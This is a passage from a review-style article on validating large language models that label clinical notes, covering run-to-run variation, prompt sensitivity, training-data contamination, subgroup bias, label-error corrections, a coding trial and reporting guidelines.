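The article reports better agreement for Spanish and Italian than for English, but language is a weak explanation because the sites with the highest and lowest agreement both had English notes. Each pair of physicians judged only its own hospital's notes, so a strict pair would make GPT-4 look worse at that site. All the physicians saw GPT-4's answer before writing their own, which may have anchored them. The pair in Singapore also misunderstood the instructions and compared their responses before submitting them.

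Both physicians rejected 80 of GPT-4's answers. In 47 of them, GPT-4 had drawn a wrong inference or failed to draw an obvious one, and in 23 it had missed something stated in the note. The other 10 were hallucinations, including the claim that a 63-year-old falls outside the age range 18 to 65.

### Ten runs of the same test

Prompted models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same note can receive a different label when the model is run again. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, measured this effect in a system that ran gpt-oss-120B inside a Munich hospital. The system planned its own searches through the records of 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and answered 469 questions, from whether a patient had ever had pneumonia to whether they were eligible for a particular treatment. This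 is harder than labelling one note, but many of the questions are similar to those a note classifier answers.

Over ten runs, the system matched the experts' agreed answers 79.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points and a low of 77.8%. The choice of test questions mattered more than the variation between runs, since the 95% confidence interval for the average was 76.4% to 82.8%.

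A simpler method, which searched the records repeatedly without the planning and specialised tools, averaged 75.4%, with twice the standard deviation (2.2 points). If the runs are independent and normally distributed, the simpler method would score higher in about 4% of comparisons that used a single run of each.

Individual labels can change between runs even when overall accuracy stays the same. Two runs that are each 80% accurate could be wrong on entirely different notes, in which case 40% of the labels would switch between right and wrong. A hospital that labels each note once needs to know how many labels change between runs, as well as how much overall accuracy changes.

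#### Which errors would change treatment?

A senior haematologist examined all 115 answers in the lowest-scoring run that differed from the reference standard:

| Judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Error that could change treatment | 33 |
| Error that would not | 24 |
| Partly correct | 6 |
| Both answers defensible | 39 |
| Reference answer wrong | 11 |
| No usable answer | 2 |

An error counted as clinically significant if it would probably lead the treating doctor to a different decision. The system made such an error on 7% of the questions. In 50 of the 115 cases, the system's answer was defensible or better than the reference.

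The system was wrong on 12.2% of questions, counting only the two kinds of error, and the experts had disagreed with each other on a similar share, 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the same haematologist wrote the questions, settled the reference answers and graded the errors. A second oncologist graded 46 of the cases without seeing the haematologist's grades, and the two agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67).

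Moll and colleagues also ran the system on 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, which came from a different hospital and was in a different language. It scored 84.9%, higher than on the original data, but nearly three quarters of the simplest MIMIC questions had "no" as the answer, which may have made them easier.

### The same notes with another prompt

*The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, from August 2026, gave 12 small, locally run models the same 1,000 descriptions of patients' complaints from clinics in Wuhan. The models had to report which of six symptoms each patient had. The researchers tried a basic prompt that gave the model no role, a prompt with task instructions but no examples, and one with examples. These are the macro F1 scores for four of the models:

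| Model | Basic | Instructions | Instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The basic prompt was the best for Qwen3 8B and the worst for Qwen3 1.7B. The 8B model scored 0.26 higher than the 1.7B model with the basic prompt, but 0.07 lower with the instructions. A comparison of models that uses one prompt may therefore be measuring which model suits that prompt. The researchers describe the gains from prompting as small, which is fair as an average because improvements in some models cancel losses in others. But the choice of prompt changed DeepSeek-R1 7B's score by as much as 0.34.

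Some of these gaps may come from formatting, because the researchers recorded unreadable replies as "no symptoms". Larger models may be less sensitive to the prompt, but in the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5's score also depended on the choice of example.

### Has the model already seen the test?

Approved researchers anywhere can obtain the MIMIC and i2b2 notes. If these notes, or text derived from them, were in a model's training data, the model may score higher on them than on a hospital's private records. Training on the notes with their labels is a more serious problem than training on the notes alone, because the model could then recall the answers.

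Developers of open models sometimes disclose their training data. ClinicalBERT and GatorTron, for example, were both pretrained on MIMIC-III text, so MIMIC-III notes don't count as unseen data for either model. Companies that sell closed models generally don't disclose their training data, so researchers have to look for signs that a dataset was included.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, cut 200 MIMIC radiology reports in the middle of the findings and asked three models to continue them. GPT-5.5 reproduced at least ten consecutive words of the real text in 6.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.2%, and the open model Nemotron in none. No continuation shared ten consecutive words with a randomly chosen report. The matches suggest that GPT-5.5 and Claude may have memorized some of the reports, but radiologists use many stock phrases, and the first half of a report makes the second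 half easier to guess.

A negative result proves even less. *Osler* (2026) describes medical models trained on a corpus that was 35.4% MIMIC-IV data. When the developers gave one of the models the openings of 300 MIMIC discharge notes, it never reproduced two tokens in a row.

The developers also tried a more sensitive test, which used the probability a model assigned to the correct answer to guess whether an item came from the training data or was newer and unseen. A score of 0.5 is chance. Before any training on MIMIC, the models already scored about 0.54, because older and newer admissions differ in wording and case mix. Training added only 0.025 for the smaller model and 0.047 for the larger. Someone testing a closed model usually lacks the developers' full access to the model and exact knowledge of which items were used in training.

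For closed models, nobody outside the companies can say how much exposure to the notes during training has raised MIMIC scores, if at all. For i2b2, the evidence is only indirect. GPT-3.5 did worse on the public i2b2 notes than on the Pakistani hospital's private ones. Memorised answers should produce the opposite result, but the two sets differ in other ways. Private notes written after a model's training ended avoid the problem.

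### Differences between patient groups

A classifier may find a disease less often in one group of patients because doctors record it less often, or because the model misreads that group's notes more often. If the model finds only cases that the notes document, then

$$P(\text{found}\mid\text{disease})=P(\text{documented}\mid\text{disease})\times P(\text{found}\mid\text{documented})$$

Suppose doctors document depression for 90% of the depressed patients in one group and 60% in another, and a model finds 90% of the documented cases in both. The model then finds 81% of all depressed patients in the first group and 54% in the second. A study that takes its reference standard from the notes would report a recall of 90% for both groups and miss the gap. A better model wouldn't close the gap, because the information isn't in the notes.

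There is much less evidence on patient groups than on hospitals. Li and colleagues come closest to separating the two causes, using 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV. They used a language model to check whether the record at admission contained direct evidence for each diagnosis. The share of diagnoses with such evidence differed by at most five percentage points between patient groups, and did not differ by sex. Yet every system they tested did worse the older the patients were, including models that had never been trained on the dataset.

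Missing documentation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline with age. The decline may not reflect a bias against older patients as such, because their records are often longer and list more illnesses. The language model's check of the evidence was also imperfect, since at least three of four clinicians confirmed its verdict in only 76% of a sample. The systems also had to produce diagnoses from admission records, so the task partly tested their ability to diagnose.

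### Model updates and old results

Changing the model can overturn a study's main conclusion. Moll and colleagues repeated their comparison with four other models. These are the average percentages of answers that matched the experts':

| Model | Repeated search | Whole record in the prompt | Planned searches and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 75.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 72.1 | 68.4 | 77.4 |
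| GLM-4.5-Air | 68.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 76.5 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |

With gpt-oss-120B, the elaborate system was clearly the best of the three methods. With Gemma 4, a much smaller model, all three methods did better than the elaborate system had with gpt-oss-120B, and the elaborate system had no advantage. A hospital that read only the main result might build a complicated system that it wouldn't need with a different model.

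Published results also lag behind model releases. Researchers must get permission to use the notes, label them and take the article through review. The Wuhan study took only four months from submission to publication. The three-language study appeared eleven months after note collection ended in February 2024. Hasheminasab and colleagues published their GPT-3.5 results in February 2026, and the November 2026 benchmark of 46 models included almost none released after 2024.

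An upgrade can replace false alarms with missed cases, as happened with some of the Qwen models in that benchmark, so a reader can't adjust older error rates by assuming that newer models make fewer of the same mistakes. The causes of errors in older studies, such as unstated local rules, are more likely to apply to newer models than the error rates are.

A hospital can avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed version of a model on its own computers, though its notes will still change over time. If it uses a hosted model, it has to check whether the provider has replaced the version offered under the same name. Rerunning the model on a set of labelled notes shows what an update has changed, provided that the team compares individual labels as well as accuracy. If a research team switches versions halfway through a study and the new one finds more of the true cases, the team will record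 a false rise in the disease.

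## What must be shown before the labels are used?

A hospital or research team needs to show that the errors left in the labels are tolerable for their intended use. No single accuracy figure can show this for every use. If staff check each patient the model flags before inviting them into a study, the model can wrongly flag many patients without much harm. The same errors could badly distort a study that uses the labels unchecked. The team has to test the model on notes like those it will classify, which for an uncommon diagnosis usually means reading thousands of them.

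### Which errors matter for each use

| Use | Error that usually costs more | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patients to invite into a study | A missed patient, if staff check everyone the model labels | Nobody, unless staff also read records without the label |
| Counting cases or comparing risks from unchecked labels | A false label, when the condition is uncommon | Nobody, unless the team reads a sample of records |
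| Billing | A code that the record doesn't support | A coder before the claim goes out, or the payer's auditor afterwards |
| Triggering an alert | A missed case, if the condition is urgent and treatable | Perhaps nobody until the patient gets worse |
| Informing treatment | Either, depending on the treatment | The treating doctor, if the label links to the passage behind it |

Missed cases leave no label for anyone to check, so a team has to search for them. If it waits for complaints, it will hear mostly about false labels.

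The harm from an error can depend on how common errors are. Doctors will learn to ignore an alert that is wrong five times out of six, even when it is right. When labels guide treatment, the balance between the harms of missed and false diagnoses depends on the disease. If a model misses atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes), a doctor may not consider a blood thinner. A patient wrongly labeled as having it may get a drug that can cause bleeding, for no benefit.

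The US False Claims Act makes a hospital liable for knowingly submitting false claims to the government, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A hospital that billed from model-assigned codes without testing them could find the practice hard to defend.

### How label errors distort a study

Suppose a team uses a model with 90% recall and 98% specificity to identify a disease in 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have it. The model finds 450 of the 500 true cases. It also wrongly labels 190 of the other 9,500 patients, so about 30% of the 640 labelled patients don't have the disease.

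Now suppose that 20% of patients with the disease die within a year, against 5% of those without it. The true risk ratio is 4. The team compares labelled patients with unlabelled ones and, leaving chance aside, gets

$$\frac{(450\times0.20+190\times0.05)/640}{(50\times0.20+9{,}310\times0.05)/9{,}360}=\frac{0.1555}{0.0508}\approx3.1$$

False positives cause nearly all the error in this ratio. Perfect recall would raise the ratio only to 3.2, whereas perfect specificity would raise it to 3.9. A team planning this study should therefore focus on removing false positives, even though a recall of 90% looks worse than a specificity of 98%.

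#### Recovering the true number of cases

The model labels 6.4% of the patients, when 5% have the disease. A formula by Rogan and Gladen corrects the figure. If $p^*$ is the share of patients with the label, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat p=\frac{p^*+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.064+0.98-1}{0.90+0.98-1}=0.05$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this formula by writing the share of patients labelled with the disease as the sum of true cases found and false alarms, then solving for the prevalence. The formula fails if recall and specificity add up to 1, because the model is then as likely to label a patient without the disease as one with it.

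The harder requirement is knowing the model's recall and specificity. The method needs unbiased estimates of both for the application in question, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Recall and specificity also have to stay constant, as *From case counts to probability sampling* notes in a simulation of disease surveillance. A small mistake in specificity matters a lot. If the team thought its model's specificity was 97% when it was actually 98%, it would calculate a prevalence of 3.9%. A one-point mistake in recall would hardly change the result.

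Correcting a prevalence estimate with accuracy figures from another hospital can therefore produce a large error. In the nursing-home study described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's specificity was 98% in Maryland and 93% at Johns Hopkins. The published figures imply that it labelled about 11% of the Johns Hopkins patients positive. Correcting that share with the Maryland accuracy figures would give a prevalence of 9.5%, more than twice the 4.5% that reviewers found.

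#### Recovering the risk ratio

Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects the number of cases but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. The team needs a further step to correct the comparison. Let $R_L$ and $R_U$ be the observed risks among labelled and unlabelled patients, and $q$ the share of unlabelled patients who have the disease (50 of 9,360, or 0.5%). The true difference in risk is

$$r_1-r_0=\frac{R_L-R_U}{\text{precision}-q}=\frac{0.1555-0.0508}{0.703-0.005}=0.15$$

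The risk without the disease is then $R_U-0.15q$, or 5%, and the risk with it is 20%, which restores the ratio of 4.

This works only if the model's errors are unrelated to the outcome, and often they won't be. Patients who die may have longer notes that mention more diseases, which gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly labels 10% of the unaffected patients who die and 1.6% of those who survive. It still raises about 190 false alarms, and its overall recall and specificity haven't changed. But the observed risk ratio is now 4.6, which exaggerates the effect, so a researcher can't assume that label errors make a finding conservative.

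To detect this, the team has to measure recall and specificity separately for patients with and without the outcome. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a more complete correction, which adjusts both prevalence and relative risk and accounts for both random and systematic error. Its example is chronic hepatitis C identified from diagnosis codes.

Corrections made without any checked records are much less well supported. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* studied diabetes in young adults without a validation sample, so two of its methods had to assume that certain patients' diabetes status contained no errors. Validation samples are often expensive or slow to obtain, as the researchers point out, but a few hundred checked records would have tested the assumption.

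### Testing the study's result directly

A research team can also run its analysis twice, once with the model's labels and once with human labels, and compare the results. Flatiron Health, a US company that sells research data drawn from cancer records, has done this for cancer progression (the growth or spread of a tumour). The company is an affiliate of the drug company Roche and has a commercial interest in the result.

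*Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025), presented at a cancer research conference, tested a model on finding progression events and their dates in the notes of patients with 14 types of cancer. Flatiron Health (2025) says that Anthropic supplied the model. The model's F1 was similar to that of expert human abstractors, and estimates of progression-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer progresses or the patient dies) were nearly identical whether they were based on the model's labels or the abstractors'. Flatiron's summary and press release give no figures for either result, so outsiders can't judge how close "similar" and "nearly identical" are.

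Flatiron scored both the model and a human abstractor against a separate human abstraction of the same records. This is a strength of the design because the human abstractor did not have the built-in advantage that the coders had in the Basel study of imaging reports.

Survival estimates can match even when the model gets individual patients wrong. If a model missed 50 real progressions and invented 50 others at similar times, the survival curve would hardly change, but 100 patients would have the wrong history. That may be acceptable for estimating average survival in a large group, but it would be less acceptable for comparing two treatments if the missed events were concentrated among patients on one of them. Cohen also told Borfitz (2025), in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, that the data would be used to build models that predict how individual patients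 respond to treatment, and similar survival curves are weak evidence that the data are accurate enough for that.

Cohen reported that the model did worse in endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer, where it had trouble telling the tests that led to a diagnosis of advanced disease from early signs of progression. Human abstractors tended to struggle with the same cases. The model and the people it was compared with may therefore share some mistakes, which would not show up in the F1 score or the survival estimates.

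The approach also depended on clinicians having written that the disease was worse. In prostate cancer, doctors often recognise progression partly by a rise in the blood marker PSA, so Magee, Ward and colleagues adapted the method to include PSA and tested it again in *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach*. When the definition of a case changes, the method needs to be validated again, even if the model stays the same.

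#### Flatiron's wider framework

Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, combine three kinds of test:

- They compare the model with expert abstractors on each variable, such as diagnosis or date of progression.
- They run automatic checks for implausible or inconsistent data, which could catch a progression dated before the diagnosis, for example.
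- They repeat analyses with the model's data and compare the results with human-abstracted data or outside standards.

The automatic checks catch errors that scores for single variables can miss. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* explains that a date that is wrong by only a few days can still put events in the wrong order.

Estevez and colleagues also compare accuracy between groups of patients. Borfitz reports that when Flatiron did this for breast cancer diagnoses, recall was lower for patients aged 75 and over than for younger patients. Cohen suggested that some older patients spend the winter elsewhere and see a different doctor there, which leaves gaps in their records.

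Cohen prefers to express a model's performance as a distance from human experts, such as five percentage points, because readers find that easier to interpret than a sensitivity of 80%. This helps in deciding whether to replace human abstractors, but it doesn't show whether the model or the abstractors are good enough, since a model can match people on a task they do badly.

### A trial in live coding

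*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* reports the strongest test of a coding system in daily hospital work, a 13-week randomised trial in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, between October and December 2024. The researchers analysed 10,688 discharge summaries. Ten certified coders alternated week by week between coding by hand and coding with suggestions from one of three models: HAN, an older neural network that also highlights key terms in the text, and two generative models, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral. The coders knew when they had a model's help but not which model it was.

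Coding was faster on average with every model than by hand. But the time saved did not follow the models' accuracy on the trial's summaries:

| Model | Precision, full codes | Recall, full codes | F1, full codes | Rank by time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.702 | 0.423 | 0.528 | 1 |
| BioMistral | 0.784 | 0.727 | 0.754 | 2 |
| HAN | 0.335 | 0.166 | 0.222 | 3 |

About two thirds of HAN's codes were wrong by this measure, and it missed five in six of the correct ones, yet coders worked faster with it than without it. The highlighting may have helped them find the relevant passages, and they may also have accepted suggestions too readily. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because the article doesn't compare the accuracy of the finished codes with and without a model's help. According to the abstract, the system saved time "while maintaining accuracy", but the accuracy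 figures in the article are for the models' own suggestions.

Even those figures may overstate the models' performance. The reference codes appear to be the ones coders entered during the trial, many of them with a model's suggestions on the screen. If a coder accepted a wrong suggestion, it would have been scored as correct.

The time saving is also less certain than is usual for a randomised trial. Coders used a model for 37% of summaries in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. Most manual coding was done early in the trial and most assisted coding late, so a lighter workload or a change of staff in December could explain part of the difference in time. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't adjust for the week. They also treated each summary as independent, although all came from the same ten people, which makes the statistics look more precise than they are.

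The trial didn't measure the costliest error for a billing department, because it didn't compare unsupported codes, rejected claims or payments between assisted and manual work. The researchers warn that including a patient's medical history in the input can lead a model to code old conditions that played no part in the current stay, and they list billing integrity as a subject for future work. An audit of a few hundred finished summaries from each workflow, by coders who didn't know which workflow had produced them, would have provided much of the evidence needed to compare rates of unsupported codes.

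One coder close to retirement left the trial rather than use the system. Among those who stayed, coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied with it than the most experienced coders. The researchers suggest that experienced coders can use the system's suggestions to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge them. With only ten coders, this explanation is a guess, but it matters if a hospital plans to rely on junior staff to catch the model's errors.

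### A validation, in order

The order of the steps matters because some lose their value if done late. For instance, a team that sets its minimum score after seeing the results can always set it low enough to pass.

1. **Define the use and the harmful errors.** The team writes down who will act on the labels, which mistakes would do harm and how many it can tolerate. The Basel researchers did this when they fixed a margin of five percentage points before their study began.
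2. **Fix the system.** This includes the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the program that reads the replies and any confidence threshold for human review. The team develops all of these on one set of notes and tests them on another. If any of them changes later, the old results no longer describe the system.
3. **Sample notes as they will arrive.** A random sample from recent months will contain the long, duplicated and badly written notes that a tidy test set leaves out. Selecting notes by keyword or existing code raises the prevalence and hides the cases that those methods miss.
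4. **Label the notes independently.** Two people read each note without seeing the model's answer or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. Their written rules should cover past illness, suspected diagnoses and notes that don't contain the answer.
5. **Report every category and type of error.** The team gives the number of missed cases, false labels and missing answers for each diagnosis, with a confidence interval. It also reports results by department and patient group, since an overall figure can hide a ward where the model fails, as it did for the South Australian coding system.
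6. **Test at a second site.** The system runs there without any adjustment. A hospital that will only ever label its own notes may learn more from a later period of its own records, but a developer who wants to sell the system elsewhere needs the second site.
7. **Run the system silently.** The model labels real notes as they come in, but nobody sees or acts on the labels. This reveals practical faults such as cut-off notes and lost replies. It also lets staff go on making their own decisions uninfluenced, so the team can compare the two fairly. In Kaohsiung, coders saw the suggestions as they worked.
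8. **Monitor it in use.** The team regularly checks new notes, including some that the model left unlabelled.

Silent running and monitoring matter because the notes and the rules keep changing. The Kaohsiung models were trained on records from 2019 to 2021 that didn't contain the code for a personal history of COVID-19, so they could not produce it. A national switch to a new version of ICD-10-CM then ended the trial early. A hospital should expect to retest its system whenever the codes change.

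The share of notes that receive a label is easy to track and can warn of a drop in precision. In the study of 10,000 patients, a fall in specificity from 98% to 97% would raise that share from 6.4% to about 7.4% and lower precision from 70% to 61%. A real rise in the disease could also raise the share, so someone has to read records to find the cause. Reading 100 labelled records a month estimates precision to within about nine percentage points, so a nine-point fall might take several months to confirm.

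### How many notes to check

Recall depends only on true cases, so the number of true cases in the sample limits how well a team can measure it. If a team expects a recall of about 90% and wants a 95% confidence interval of five points on each side, it needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.90\times0.10}{0.05^2}\approx139$$

true cases. The number of notes to read depends on how common the diagnosis is:

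| Prevalence | Notes in a random sample for about 139 true cases |
|---|---|
| 20% | 695 |
| 5% | 2,780 |
| 2% | 6,950 |
| 0.5% | 27,800 |

If two people each labelled all 6,950 notes at three minutes a note, they would spend nearly 700 hours in total. The required sample size applies to each diagnosis separately, and it grows if several notes come from the same patient. A margin of error of five percentage points is also too wide when a missed case could be fatal. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 1% of cases, a team would need to test it on about 300 true cases and find no misses.

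A sample with few cases gives only a rough estimate of recall. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of 500 random patients and a disease with a prevalence of 2%. The sample would contain about ten cases, and if the algorithm found nine of them, the confidence interval for recall would run from about 60% to nearly 100%.

The article recommends reading extra records from patients the algorithm labelled, then correcting for the uneven sampling. This saves a lot of work, but mostly in estimating precision. Suppose the team in the earlier example reads the records of 320 labelled and 320 unlabelled patients. It should find about 225 true cases among the labelled patients and only one or two among the unlabelled ones. Without the correction, recall would seem to be 99%.

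To correct it, the team counts each labelled patient as 2 people and each unlabelled patient as about 29, because those are the numbers they represent in the full group. The estimate then depends on very few records:

| Missed cases found among 320 unlabelled patients | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 84% |

One solution is to sample more heavily where missed cases are most likely. The team can divide the unlabelled patients into those with some other sign of the disease, such as a related drug, billing code or keyword, and those without one. It reads many records from the first group and some from the second, then weights the results by each group's true size. The second group still matters because it contains any missed cases that have no other sign of the disease.

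Many studies do not check the unlabelled patients. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* describes a study of bipolar disorder in which clinicians reviewed the charts of roughly 200 people out of about 50,000 and reported precision. Precision measures the share of patients in the study who had the disorder, but not how many people with the disorder the study left out or whether they differed from those it found.

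### What studies should report, and what they omit

Two guidelines cover most of the information a reader needs. One of them, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), lists 19 main items with 50 sub-items, of which 32 apply to every study. Under this guideline, researchers should report the model's name and version, the last date of its training, how they designed the prompts and with what data, and, for classification, how they chose any threshold. The items on labelling cover the annotators' instructions, experience and agreement. Studies that evaluate a model should state who will use it, for what, and with how much human oversight.

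Reichenpfader, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *The consensus-based CINEX guideline for reporting clinical information extraction studies*, published a more specific list in August 2026. Its 29 items apply to any system that extracts or classifies information from clinical text, including older encoders and rule-based programs. Several address problems that make published scores hard to interpret:

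- Researchers should explain how the system handles negation, uncertainty, time and mentions of family members. By the CINEX team's assessment, TRIPOD-LLM doesn't cover this at all.
- They should give results for each type of information, the formula for every measure and the method of averaging.
- They should include a confusion matrix for classification tasks and describe the errors.
- They should report a test at another institution or acknowledge its absence as a limitation.

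Under these two guidelines, the Knoxville cancer study's researchers would have had to report which entries they used to train BioBERT, which version of Llama they ran and how they calculated F1.

The CINEX guideline is new and has limits. Twenty experts took part in the first round, nine of them from Switzerland, and some had also helped write it. Nobody has yet tested whether the guideline improves published studies. Reichenpfader and colleagues stress that following it doesn't guarantee a good study. For example, a team can describe its reference standard in full detail even if that standard is poor.

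Published studies have often left out even the basics. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published between late 2022 and the end of 2024:

| Information | Share of studies that gave it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date on which the researchers used the model | 35.8% |
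| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Number of times they ran each query | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

Without the model version and the prompt, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the result applies to a model now on sale. Reporting didn't improve after the TRIPOD-LLM guideline first appeared online in July 2024, and the share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. The later studies came out within about five months of the guideline, too soon for a fair test of it, because many researchers must have finished their work before they could read it. The review also covers many studies of image interpretation and exam-style questions, so the percentages may differ for note classification.

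Reviews in other specialties found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* scored kidney-disease studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often left out details of the data and prompts, and that few discussed fairness or practical use. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of work on breast cancer pathology reports, only one study tested its system across institutions. The reviewers advise hospitals to validate any system locally before using it. All 65 studies in the review by Sakai and Lam used accuracy-type measures. More than 80% used English text, so a hospital working in another language has much less evidence.

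Researchers also rarely measure how the remaining errors affect work that uses the labels. *Who labels best?*, a May 2026 comparison of ways to label CT reports on pulmonary embolism, found that language models matched or beat a rule-based program. The paper acknowledges that it didn't assess how errors would affect outcome studies, estimates of patients' risk or measures of hospital quality.
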